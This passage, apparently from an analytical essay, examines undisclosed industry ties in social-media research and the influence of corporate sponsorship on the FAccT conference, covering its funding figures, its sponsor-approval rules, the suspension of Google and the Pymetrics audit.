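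Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that 194 of the 295 papers had a known tie through an author or editor, but 194 is probably a misprint for 174. Adding 51% of the other 101 papers to 194 would give about 245 papers, or 83%. With 174, the result would be 80%, and both ends of their published range (74% to 85%) would also come out right. Their other results also fit 174, since about 145 papers had authors with ties and editors with ties handled about 58. If half of those 58 also had authors with ties, the editors would add about 29 papers, for a total of 174. The share of papers with a known tie is therefore probably closer to 59% than to 66%.

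The rise from 59% to 80% therefore depends entirely on 82 reviewers who agreed to let journals print their names. They may differ from anonymous reviewers, and the published range doesn't account for that. The calculation also assumes that editors choose a paper's two reviewers independently. If editors tend to pick both from the same circle, the ties will be concentrated in fewer papers and the true figure will be lower. With three reviewers per paper, the estimate would rise to about 86%.

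Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that at most one paper in five is independent of "industry influence". That conclusion is stronger than their data support, because the data show only links between people and companies. A paper would count among the other 80% if one of its reviewers had written an unrelated article with a Microsoft engineer two years earlier.

### Topics and attention

The team then sorted the papers into five groups by how many sources they cited in common. If companies had no preference among topics, about half the papers in each group would have ties. This was roughly true of mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks. But ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on what the team calls platform dynamics.

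One would expect this pattern if company money drew attention from products to users. In their 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues had already given examples, including a Facebook study that attributed polarization more to users than to the algorithm. The papers on misinformation often described experiments in which people decided whether to share false headlines, while the other group used more terms about network structure. But a paper on network structure is not necessarily about a company's design choices, so the contrast between users and products is less clear than the labels suggest.

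Papers with ties also received about twice as much attention as the rest. Researchers cited them more, and they appeared more often in policy documents, the news, social media and Wikipedia.

Papers on misinformation, where company ties were common, had half as many citations each as papers on platform dynamics, where ties were rare. There were nearly twice as many misinformation papers, so the two topics had similar citation totals. Company ties may have helped the misinformation literature grow, but they did not make its typical paper more influential among researchers.

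### Other explanations

Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causes. Fame could explain much of the difference in attention. A company that wants good advice, or good publicity, will approach well-known researchers, whose papers would have attracted readers anyway. Well-known researchers also have more co-authors, so it is more likely that at least one co-author works for Google. The link between publishing often in top journals and having a tie would then be weak evidence of what companies do.

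Companies may also have chosen people who already studied misinformation, which would be industrial selection. A few people held most of the ties, so two or three productive research groups could account for much of the difference between topics.

Access to data may also explain the extra attention, since journals and reporters notice research that uses a platform's own records. But only about a sixth of the papers with ties had a company employee as a co-author. If the rest had drawn ordinary attention, these papers would have needed seven times as much to double the average. A handful of very famous papers could do that, and some academics get data without a company co-author, but access seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. It explains the difference in topics even less well, since researchers can use an online survey to test how people respond to false headlines.

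The definition of a tie is also broad. Past collaborations with a company's employees were the most common kind, followed by funding, and employment was fairly rare. An author who once wrote a paper with a former student at Google might honestly believe that "no competing interests" was the right answer. If this were the main reason for the missing disclosures, collaborations should make up a larger share of the undisclosed ties than of the disclosed ones, but the team found similar proportions in both. That weakens the explanation that authors didn't think collaborations counted, though some may not have known the rules at all.

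The records also leave out much of what worries critics, including consulting, shares, board seats and unrestricted gifts, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound. They are right about the total number of ties. A narrower definition, limited to current funding and employment, would give a lower number, but more researchers would probably agree that omitting those ties was a failure to disclose.

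### The auditors' own ties

Bak-Coleman and colleagues declared their interests in more detail than most authors do. Google paid for Carl Bergstrom's and Jevin West's accommodation at a conference in 2021, and Meta paid for West's in 2023. Amazon paid both men for a talk in 2022. West was also named on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received none of the money, and his and Bergstrom's research centre has had funding and computing credits from Microsoft. Joseph Bak-Coleman has worked as a paid consultant for the United Nations. The audit would have missed most hotel stays and speaking fees like these for other researchers.

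None of these ties gives the team an obvious reason to exaggerate. Their earlier views may matter more, because three months before the audit the same four researchers had argued that industry was already manipulating this research. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat their counts, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

The audit will be difficult to repeat because the team has not released its data or most of its code, saying that it could not hide the identities of the people in the records. That caution is understandable after the complaints about the list of "Google academics". But any researcher the team wrongly counted cannot find out, and outsiders can't see how the results would change if past collaborations were excluded. The team could let an independent auditor check a random sample of the records in confidence.

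### How to test whether funding has an effect

Funders don't award grants at random, which is often a problem for researchers who study funding. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of how funding relates to the use of AI in science, notes that some projects may seek private money because of what they already plan to do. Comparing funded and unfunded papers can't separate the effect of those plans from the effect of the money.

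One solution is to follow the same people over time, which removes differences in fame, training and discipline that stay constant. Suppose 60 researchers receive Meta grants in 2020, and the share of their papers about users rises from 30% in the three years before to 50% in the three years after. If the share also rises from 30% to 45% among similar researchers without grants, perhaps because the pandemic made misinformation a popular topic, at most 5 points of the 20-point rise could be due to the grants.

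Even those 5 points might not be due to the money. A researcher who becomes interested in false headlines in 2019 is more likely to apply for a grant on them in 2020, so the change of interest would come before the grant. Researchers can look for this by checking whether grant winners were already moving towards the topic before applying. They can't rule it out if the change of interest and the application came within a few months of each other.

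Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one deals with this problem better, because both groups had similar plans when they applied. If a panel funded every proposal that scored 80 or more out of 100, those that scored 80 or 81 were probably not much better than those that scored 78 or 79.

The fairness programme that Amazon shared with the US National Science Foundation would be a natural place to try this, because the foundation ran the peer review and should know which proposals just missed. But the 2022 round had only 13 winners. If researchers found 40 narrow winners and 40 narrow losers over several competitions, and 60% of the winners and 40% of the losers later worked mainly on technical fixes, a gap that size would turn up by chance about 7% of the time. The same gap would be convincing with 100 people in each group.

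Amazon also had no vote on the winners, so the programme might show a smaller effect than grants that a company awards by itself. To study such grants, researchers would need the company's scores and the names of the people it turned down, and a company has little reason to provide them. A university or public body could require the company to share both as a condition of accepting its money. If companies or public bodies awarded some grants by lottery, as O'Connor and Freeborn suggest for other reasons, the comparison would be even more reliable and researchers would not need the scores.

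With any of these designs, researchers would also have to compare how much people published, or they could miss industrial selection.

### What an audit of FAccT and AIES would need

A similar audit of AI ethics research would be feasible. FAccT accepted 325 papers in 2026 (FAccT, 2026), slightly more than Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined in total. Two or three years of papers from FAccT and AIES would provide a much larger sample.

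The auditor would first have to decide what counts as an undisclosed tie, because FAccT's rules have changed. From 2022, authors had to acknowledge any funding that directly supported a paper. FAccT's *Funding Sources Disclosure* announced that from 2023 they would also have to disclose financial interests from the previous 36 months, including consulting, travel and seats on advisory boards. They would have to describe each funder's role in the study too, which would have told readers whether a company had approved the manuscript. But the author guide that FAccT (2026) updated in August lists a statement of competing interests among the sections that authors "may include", and doesn't specify how far back it should go.

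The same guide requires every author to state whether they used generative AI to write the paper. FAccT can reject a paper for not disclosing that ChatGPT was used to polish the grammar, but the guide apparently has no rule against leaving out a grant from OpenAI. AIES asks for even less. Its call for papers, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), invites optional statements on ethics, adverse impacts and the researcher's own position, but does not mention funding or competing interests.

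An audit could apply the 36-month standard to every paper at both conferences, whatever the rules were at the time, to show how much readers were not told. The auditor should report papers that were subject to a disclosure rule separately from those that were not, because it would be unfair to say authors broke a rule that didn't apply to them.

The list of companies would also have to change, because X matters less to AI ethics than OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Nvidia do. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a completed checklist that would suit the purpose. It covers ties to any company with a financial interest in language models, including past funding, free computing or model access, former jobs, shares and relatives who work there, whether or not the authors think these ties affected the research. In a few lines, the authors disclose that one of them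 works for a bank and that a Swiss public funder paid about $70 for the other's use of the models.

For past papers, the auditor would have to search CVs as well as public databases, because the databases missed so much of the editors' company funding in the social media audit. Reading every author's CV would be slow, but a random sample of 100 or 200 would be enough to estimate how many ties the databases had missed. Young researchers and people outside universities may not post a detailed CV, so the auditor should report unknown cases as unknown, not as independent.

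Auditing reviewers' ties would require the conferences' help. In 2026 FAccT used 640 reviewers and 126 area chairs, who oversee the reviewing. Both groups already register their employers and recent collaborators so that the conference can avoid assigning them papers by people they know. With their consent, FAccT could also ask about company ties and publish only the totals. This would replace the weakest step in the social media estimate with a direct count. FAccT has some experience with such disclosure, as its executive committee members published their own funding and interests for the previous three years in *EC Funding Disclosure* (2022) that April.

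Authors also choose a main focus area when they submit a paper to FAccT. In 2026, 115 of the accepted papers were mainly about evaluations, 40 about power and practice, and 32 about developing and deploying systems. An auditor could use these areas to compare how common ties are, without inventing categories afterwards. One year of papers would not be enough, because chance alone could easily produce a gap of 15 percentage points between the papers on power and those on evaluations. With five years of papers, a gap that size would be strong evidence that ties and topics are related, and the auditor could then check whether authors had the ties before they chose the topics.

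## Has sponsorship shaped the FAccT conference?

Companies have sponsored FAccT since at least 2019, and critics argue that this has helped them capture the conference. An audit of authors' ties would not cover this sponsorship.

### Who has paid

FAccT grew out of a series of workshops and held its first full conference in 2018. The table covers the four years with the fullest lists of sponsors. Young and colleagues took the names for 2019 and 2021 from the conference's website. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) lists the names and amounts for 2022. The conference's executive committee had requested the review after members complained. The names for 2025 come from ACM's press release *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens to Shape the Future* (2025).

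| Year | Companies | Foundations and research institutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | DeepMind, Google, Microsoft, Spotify, Twitter | Ford, Knight and MacArthur foundations, Luminate, Open Society Foundations, Schmidt Futures |
| 2021 | DeepMind, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Twitter | Ford, MacArthur and Sloan foundations, Luminate, Vector Institute |
| 2022 | Amazon, DeepMind, LG, Microsoft, Naver, Sony AI, Twitter | MacArthur and Sloan foundations, Luminate |
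| 2025 | Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony, TikTok | Schmidt Sciences, Trustworthy Data Science & Security |

Wikipedia's *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency* lists DeepMind, Facebook, Google and three foundations as sponsors in 2020, citing the conference's own page. Microsoft says it supported the 2024 conference.

Companies made up five of the conference's eleven sponsors in 2019 and seven of its nine in 2025. The Ford and MacArthur foundations and Luminate, a charity set up by the founder of eBay, sponsored it in both 2019 and 2021 but were missing from the 2025 list. Counting sponsors gives only a rough idea of companies' share of the funding, because sponsors give very different amounts. In 2022, DeepMind, Amazon, Sony AI and Luminate each paid $75,000, the most any sponsor gave, while Microsoft paid $5,000. Companies provided $260,000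 of that year's $365,000 total, or 71%.

### What the money pays for

FAccT spent $786,500 in 2022. It received $187,000 from registration fees, $365,000 from sponsors and $223,000 from a one-off ACM fund. Fees did not cover the conference's core costs, although Thomas Dietterich had said they did at every conference he had worked on. Barocas and Hildebrandt count the venue, streaming, online platform, event management and ACM's own charge as essential, and put the total at $386,500. These items add up to $336,500 in their table, so the higher total seems to include $50,000 for invited speakers by mistake. Fees therefore fell about $150,000 short of the essential costs, rather than the nearly $200,000 Barocas and Hildebrandt report. The ACM fund could have covered the shortfall that year, but it was about to run out.

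Much of the rest went on helping people to attend. Travel support and accessibility grants cost $190,000, and a scholars' programme and a keynote for community groups cost another $80,000. Together these came to $270,000, slightly more than the companies gave in total. If the companies had withdrawn, FAccT could still have met, but it might have had to turn away students and campaigners from poorer countries. Young and colleagues, who think companies have too much influence at FAccT, want more of these people to attend.

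Barocas and Hildebrandt offer several arguments for taking company money. They suggest that sponsors may take more notice of the research, which could increase its impact, and that raising registration fees instead might put off people from industry. They compare sponsorship to a tax on firms that help cause the problems the conference studies, though they would prefer real taxes and public funding bodies. They point out that a conference that turns to foundations competes for money with civil society groups, which have fewer other sources. Foundations may not be independent of the industry either. The one large foundation on the 2025 list, Schmidt Sciences, is funded by Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google.

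They nevertheless recommended that registration fees cover all the essentials, that no sponsor give more than 20% of the sponsorship money, and that industry's share eventually fall below half. The four largest sponsors in 2022 each gave 20.5%, just over the proposed limit. The 2025 sponsor list suggests that industry's share has instead risen, although the amounts given might show otherwise.

### What a sponsor gets

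FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* lists five levels of support, from $10,000 to $75,000. Sponsors at the top level get thanks from the stage, signs at the venue, a large logo on the website and up to eight free registrations. Sponsors who pay $30,000 or more also get the contact details of attendees who agree to share them.

The contact list may be the benefit that matters most for the research, because companies can use it to recruit. A doctoral student who hopes to work for DeepMind has a reason not to annoy it, even if DeepMind has no say in whether FAccT accepts her paper. Barocas and Hildebrandt suggested giving universities, governments and civil society groups access to a similar list, so that companies would not be the only ones recruiting this way.

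FAccT's sponsorship policy gives sponsors no say over papers, tutorials, speakers, committees or prizes. Sponsors cannot buy a place in the programme, and all their money goes into a general fund, so a company cannot fund technical sessions while withholding money from critical ones. These rules block the most direct ways for a sponsor to shape the conference.

FAccT has been less consistent about parties. At the 2020 conference in Barcelona, Facebook held a reception in a restaurant that Young and colleagues compare to a wine cave. Google's AI ethics team rented a flower shop for a fair where activist groups, including one that campaigns against police surveillance in Los Angeles, ran stalls and workshops. Young and colleagues call the fair the conference's most successful showcase for activists, but add that it made Google look radical. FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial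 Support* for 2023 said the bylaws barred sponsors from organising parties or events alongside the conference. The current policy is narrower. FAccT does not support sponsors' events for recruitment or brand promotion, and says the rules on other events are under review.

Since 2022, sponsors have also needed approval. The organisers tell the steering committee, a large advisory body, which companies they plan to approach. If two members object, the committee votes. The rules favour acceptance, because the committee can reject a sponsor only if more than half its members vote and most of those who express a view say no. The committee had 72 members in 2023, so at least 37 had to vote. With fewer votes, the decision would have passed to the executive committee of six, even if every vote had been against the sponsor.

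FAccT's rules are stricter than those of most similar conferences. Barocas and Hildebrandt could find no sponsorship policy for AIES, although NeurIPS had guidelines. The Abdallas found that all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with company ties, but that finding is about affiliation rather than sponsorship. FAccT also has organisers with company ties, including a programme chair from Google in 2026. However, a workshop usually has only a few organisers, while FAccT has dozens, so it would be surprising if none of FAccT's worked for a company.

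Outsiders still can't easily see how much each sponsor paid. Barocas and Hildebrandt wanted the conference to publish its budget online, including the amount from each sponsor. Under its current policy, FAccT promises to present a projected budget at the annual members' meeting and post the final figures on its Slack channel, which makes its funding easier for members to follow than for outsiders such as journalists.

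### Influence without sponsorship

Microsoft was the smallest sponsor in 2022 but had one of the largest roles. Microsoft (2022) lists 17 accepted papers, a keynote speaker and two tutorials among its contributions, and names nine members of the steering committee. Barocas and Hildebrandt count seven of the 72 members as from Microsoft, and 18 as having ties to companies that often sponsor the conference. Barocas works at Microsoft Research, a conflict of interest that he and Hildebrandt disclose in their review.

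Microsoft cannot have bought that position with $5,000. It employs many fairness researchers, who write papers and volunteer to help run the conference. In 2026 roughly a fifth of the area chairs listed a company as their employer, and eight of them worked for Google. These people would still take part if FAccT refused all company sponsorship.

This makes sponsorship less important to the capture claim than critics of sponsorship sometimes suggest, and it means that rules for sponsors can't settle the matter. Barocas and Hildebrandt proposed limiting how many committee members could come from one organisation and keeping members out of votes on their own employers or funders. They also proposed that everyone on the steering committee declare, as FAccT's executive committee members did in 2022, that no employer or funder had told them how to decide.

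### Google's suspension

In March 2021 FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship to protest the departure of Timnit Gebru and another leading AI ethics researcher, according to Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding*. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a member of the conference's committee, said dropping Google was "in the best interests of the community" while FAccT revised its policy.

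FAccT's break with Google was only partial. It refused the company's money, but FAccT (2021) thanked DeepMind, which had the same parent company, among that year's funders. The conference did not reduce the role of Google's staff either. One of its general chairs worked for Google, as did one of the two people in charge of sponsorship. It was reasonable to keep them, since they had not made the decision that caused the protest.

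In 2022 the steering committee used the approval vote, one result of the revision, to reject Google and Meta, Facebook's parent. The conference took $75,000 each from DeepMind and Amazon that year. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that members had simply rejected whichever companies had been in the news, although other companies had much in common with those rejected. The two still opposed detailed criteria, partly because a company that met them could present its acceptance as a moral endorsement.

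By 2025 Meta was sponsoring the conference again. Google was too, in effect, through DeepMind, which it had merged with its main AI research group in 2023.

FAccT turned down two of the world's richest companies and still raised $365,000, which suggests that it can afford to offend a large company. However, it suspended Google over the treatment of researchers whom many people at the conference knew. It is harder to say whether FAccT would refuse a sponsor over harm to strangers, such as people arrested because of a face recognition error.

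### The Pymetrics audit

Young and colleagues base their case for capture on a single 2021 paper about Pymetrics, a company that sold software for screening job applicants. Applicants completed tasks similar to those in IQ tests, and the software scored how closely their results resembled those of the employer's successful staff.

Pymetrics paid a team at Northeastern University, led by the computer scientist Christo Wilson, to audit its software. The company and the team agreed on what the audit would cover, and the company gave the team its source code and details of how the model worked. Four of the paper's eight authors were Pymetrics employees. The company's chief executive was listed last, a position that computer scientists often reserve for the senior author.

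The audit found that the Pymetrics software passed the four-fifths rule in US hiring guidelines. Under this rule, a selection method has an "adverse impact" if it chooses people from one race, sex or ethnic group at less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. A program that recommends 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 women fails, because 18 is 60% of 30. It would pass if it recommended 24 of every 100 women.

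Passing the rule leaves much about a program untested. A program that chose applicants by lottery would normally pass, because it would pick every group at about the same rate. The rule doesn't cover disability, so a program could pass while screening out disabled applicants. (Young and colleagues list more groups as protected by US law, but their list is the one in British law.) The rule also doesn't address whether an employer should choose people because they resemble its current staff.

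Young and colleagues report that the auditors' paper defended the arrangement on three grounds. It disclosed the funding, the relationship with Pymetrics and the limits on the audit. It said that the auditors had complete independence and worked at "arms length", and that the company had contributed to the background, design and discussion but had not changed the methods or results. It also described a way to examine software that companies normally keep secret. Without the source code, an outsider could at best send in test applications and study the scores.

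Young and colleagues accept that the authors were candid but doubt that they would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. They give no evidence for this doubt. If the auditors were as independent as they said, they should have been free to publish a failure.

The complaint about scope is stronger. Even if the auditors got every number right and disclosed all their funding, Pymetrics still helped decide what they tested, and it had already run that test internally and expected to pass. Young and colleagues wanted the paper to consider power as well, including whether such software mainly protects employers from discrimination claims. Readers can learn from disclosure that nobody examined this, but disclosure does not get anyone to examine it. Repeating the audit would not help either, because it would only confirm the answer to the same narrow question.

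This is agenda bias within a single study. FAccT's ban on interference by sponsors could not have prevented it, because Pymetrics paid for the research but is not on the conference's list of sponsors for 2021.

The audit still had some value. The four-fifths rule matters to employers because regulators use it, and a failure would have been important news. Young and colleagues would have preferred a broader study, but Pymetrics might not have opened its code for one. A fair compromise would be to let the company protect its trade secrets while the auditors, or a public body, choose what to test.

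Young and colleagues say that Pymetrics used the paper's acceptance at FAccT to market its product as "independently audited". They object that the paper itself cites a definition under which an external auditor has no privileged access to the system and no formal link to its maker. Wilson's team had privileged access and a formal link to Pymetrics. But the Pymetrics web page they cite is from May 2020, the year before FAccT published the paper, so it is evidence that the company advertised the audit but not that it used FAccT's approval. The objection to the word "independently" still holds, since an employer reading the advertisement would not see the paper's careful disclosures.

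### What the disclosure rule can do

Wilson sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. Young and colleagues don't show that this affected the decision, and the reviewers probably didn't know who wrote the paper, because FAccT removes names before review. Anonymity stops reviewers from favouring famous colleagues, but it also hides from them that a company's chief executive helped write a paper about the company's product.

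In 2022, FAccT encouraged authors to describe the role of each employer, funder or sponsor at five stages, from the design of the study to the decision to submit it. Such a disclosure for the Pymetrics paper would have stated that the company helped with the design, supplied the code, took no part in the analysis, contributed to the text, and had four employees among the people submitting it. Readers would have understood the arrangement better from those five answers alone than from a line naming the funder.

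FAccT made the detailed version compulsory in 2023, but only in the final text of accepted papers. FAccT (2026) still told authors to leave any statement of competing interests out of their submissions, because it might identify them. After acceptance they can add one at any length, but it is now optional, whereas the earlier rule covered five stages of a study.

If the conference wants financial ties to be known during review, it could show the disclosure statement to the area chair but not to the reviewers, as *Philosophy of Science* does with its editors. The chair could then ask a reviewer whether the paper's question was too narrow, without revealing who had paid for the work.

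Young and colleagues want to go beyond individual statements and propose that ACM keep a public register of funding for whole laboratories and departments. Universities often pool their money, so a doctoral student may not know which company pays her salary. A register would also spare individuals from exposing their supervisor's funding on their own.

### What members think

In 2021 a group of FAccT members complained about missing funding disclosures and about audits that companies paid for and helped to write. A survey of 60 authors, reviewers and organisers, which Laufer and co-authors published in 2022, found similar worries. One respondent warned FAccT to be careful about giving key positions to researchers from large companies. Another said that people in industry find some questions difficult to ask. The comments show that some people had these concerns, but a survey of 60 volunteers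 can't show how common they were.

For *Taking Stock at FAccT* (2026), Dudy, Simson and Long invited members to vote online on 59 statements in the summer of 2025, and 128 people took part. Participants had written the statements, and 33 of the 59 came from a session in which six people worked in pairs.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take industry money, but only the minimum required to operate | 38% | 28% | 35% |
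| Refuse sponsorship from big corporations | 34% | 43% | 23% |
| Cut reliance on sponsors by ending financial support for attendees | 3% | 72% | 25% |
| Invite more people from industry, but give them no platform | 43% | 17% | 40% |

More people opposed a ban on big corporate sponsors than supported one, but neither side had a majority. However, more people wanted to keep industry money to a minimum than did not. Someone can hold both views by wanting less of the money without wanting to refuse it all.

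The 72% who rejected the statement did not necessarily support sponsorship. The statement combined fewer sponsors with no help for attendees, and people may have objected only to the second part. They might have been happy to raise fees for company employees instead. Also, no more than 80 people voted on the statement.

The vote differed sharply from the reaction at that year's members' meeting, where people gave a standing ovation when someone raised concerns about corporate funding. Dudy and colleagues, who were in the room, conclude that opinion is more complicated than the ovation suggested. People who think sponsorship is acceptable may not have wanted to say so in front of that crowd. Or the two groups may have been different, because most of those who voted online did so weeks after the conference.

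Dudy and colleagues can't tell how well the voters represent the membership. The voters made up about 6.5% of the people on FAccT's main Slack channel, and anyone could have voted twice by using a second device. Dudy and colleagues also disclose that Google provided computing for the study.

### The programme itself

If companies had captured FAccT completely, they would presumably not have allowed much of what it publishes. In 2021 it published the paper on large language models that preceded Gebru's departure from Google. In 2022, when companies provided 71% of the sponsorship, it published the attack by Young and colleagues.

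The 2026 conference also included harsh criticism. One of the five chairs of CRAFT, its track for activists, artists and others outside the usual academic circles, worked for Meta. The track's programme included a workshop on tactics for resisting and refusing AI, and another on mapping the minerals, energy and labour that AI consumes. A session on Iran covered the role of AI companies in military operations "with catastrophic consequences".

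Young and colleagues argue that critics who take part in FAccT lend it their credibility, so that a company-funded audit in the same proceedings looks as trustworthy as the critics' own work. In their view, the conference also keeps activists at the margins, in tracks such as CRAFT. They want many more activists and advocates to take part, perhaps even a majority of attendees.

The first point is plausible, but it makes the capture claim hard to test. If a lack of criticism shows that companies control the conference, and plenty of criticism shows that they are using the critics, no programme could count against the claim. The point about margins is easier to check. In 2026 the proceedings contained 40 papers mainly about power and practice, or 12% of the total. Such work was therefore not confined to CRAFT, but it was much less common than work on evaluations, which made up 35%.

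These shares don't show whether reviewers treated the two kinds of paper equally. FAccT accepted 33% of all submissions in 2026 but has not said how many it received in each area, though it has the figures and could easily publish them. If authors submitted 80 papers on power, reviewers accepted half of them, a higher rate than for other subjects. If authors submitted 200, reviewers accepted only a fifth.

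Says Maybe's *What the FAccT?*, an attendee's account of the 2024 conference, mentions tension between "industry-aligned and industry-challenging" people, and between those who want to help the powerful be fairer and those who want to take power from them. Critics and company researchers both help run FAccT. The 2026 area chairs included P. M. Krafft, who co-wrote the paper on capture, and Christo Wilson, whose audit that paper criticized.

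Nobody has measured how many papers researchers decided not to write or not to submit to FAccT. A scholar who hopes for a job at Microsoft might drop an idea that would embarrass the company, and one who expects FAccT to prefer technical work might send a study of police surveillance to a law journal. Neither paper would appear among the conference's rejections. Researchers could look for papers that went to other venues by asking people who publish on AI and power elsewhere whether they ever considered FAccT, and why they decided against it.

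No one has counted the people who stay away from FAccT because of its sponsors. Researchers occasionally announce such a decision, as when some from Cardiff and Amsterdam publicly withdrew from a privacy conference in 2018 because the surveillance company Palantir was sponsoring it. Most people who dislike a sponsor probably just don't register. FAccT surveys its attendees, and Dudy and colleagues recruited participants through the conference's mailing list and Slack channel, so both methods are likely to miss anyone who left years ago or never joined.
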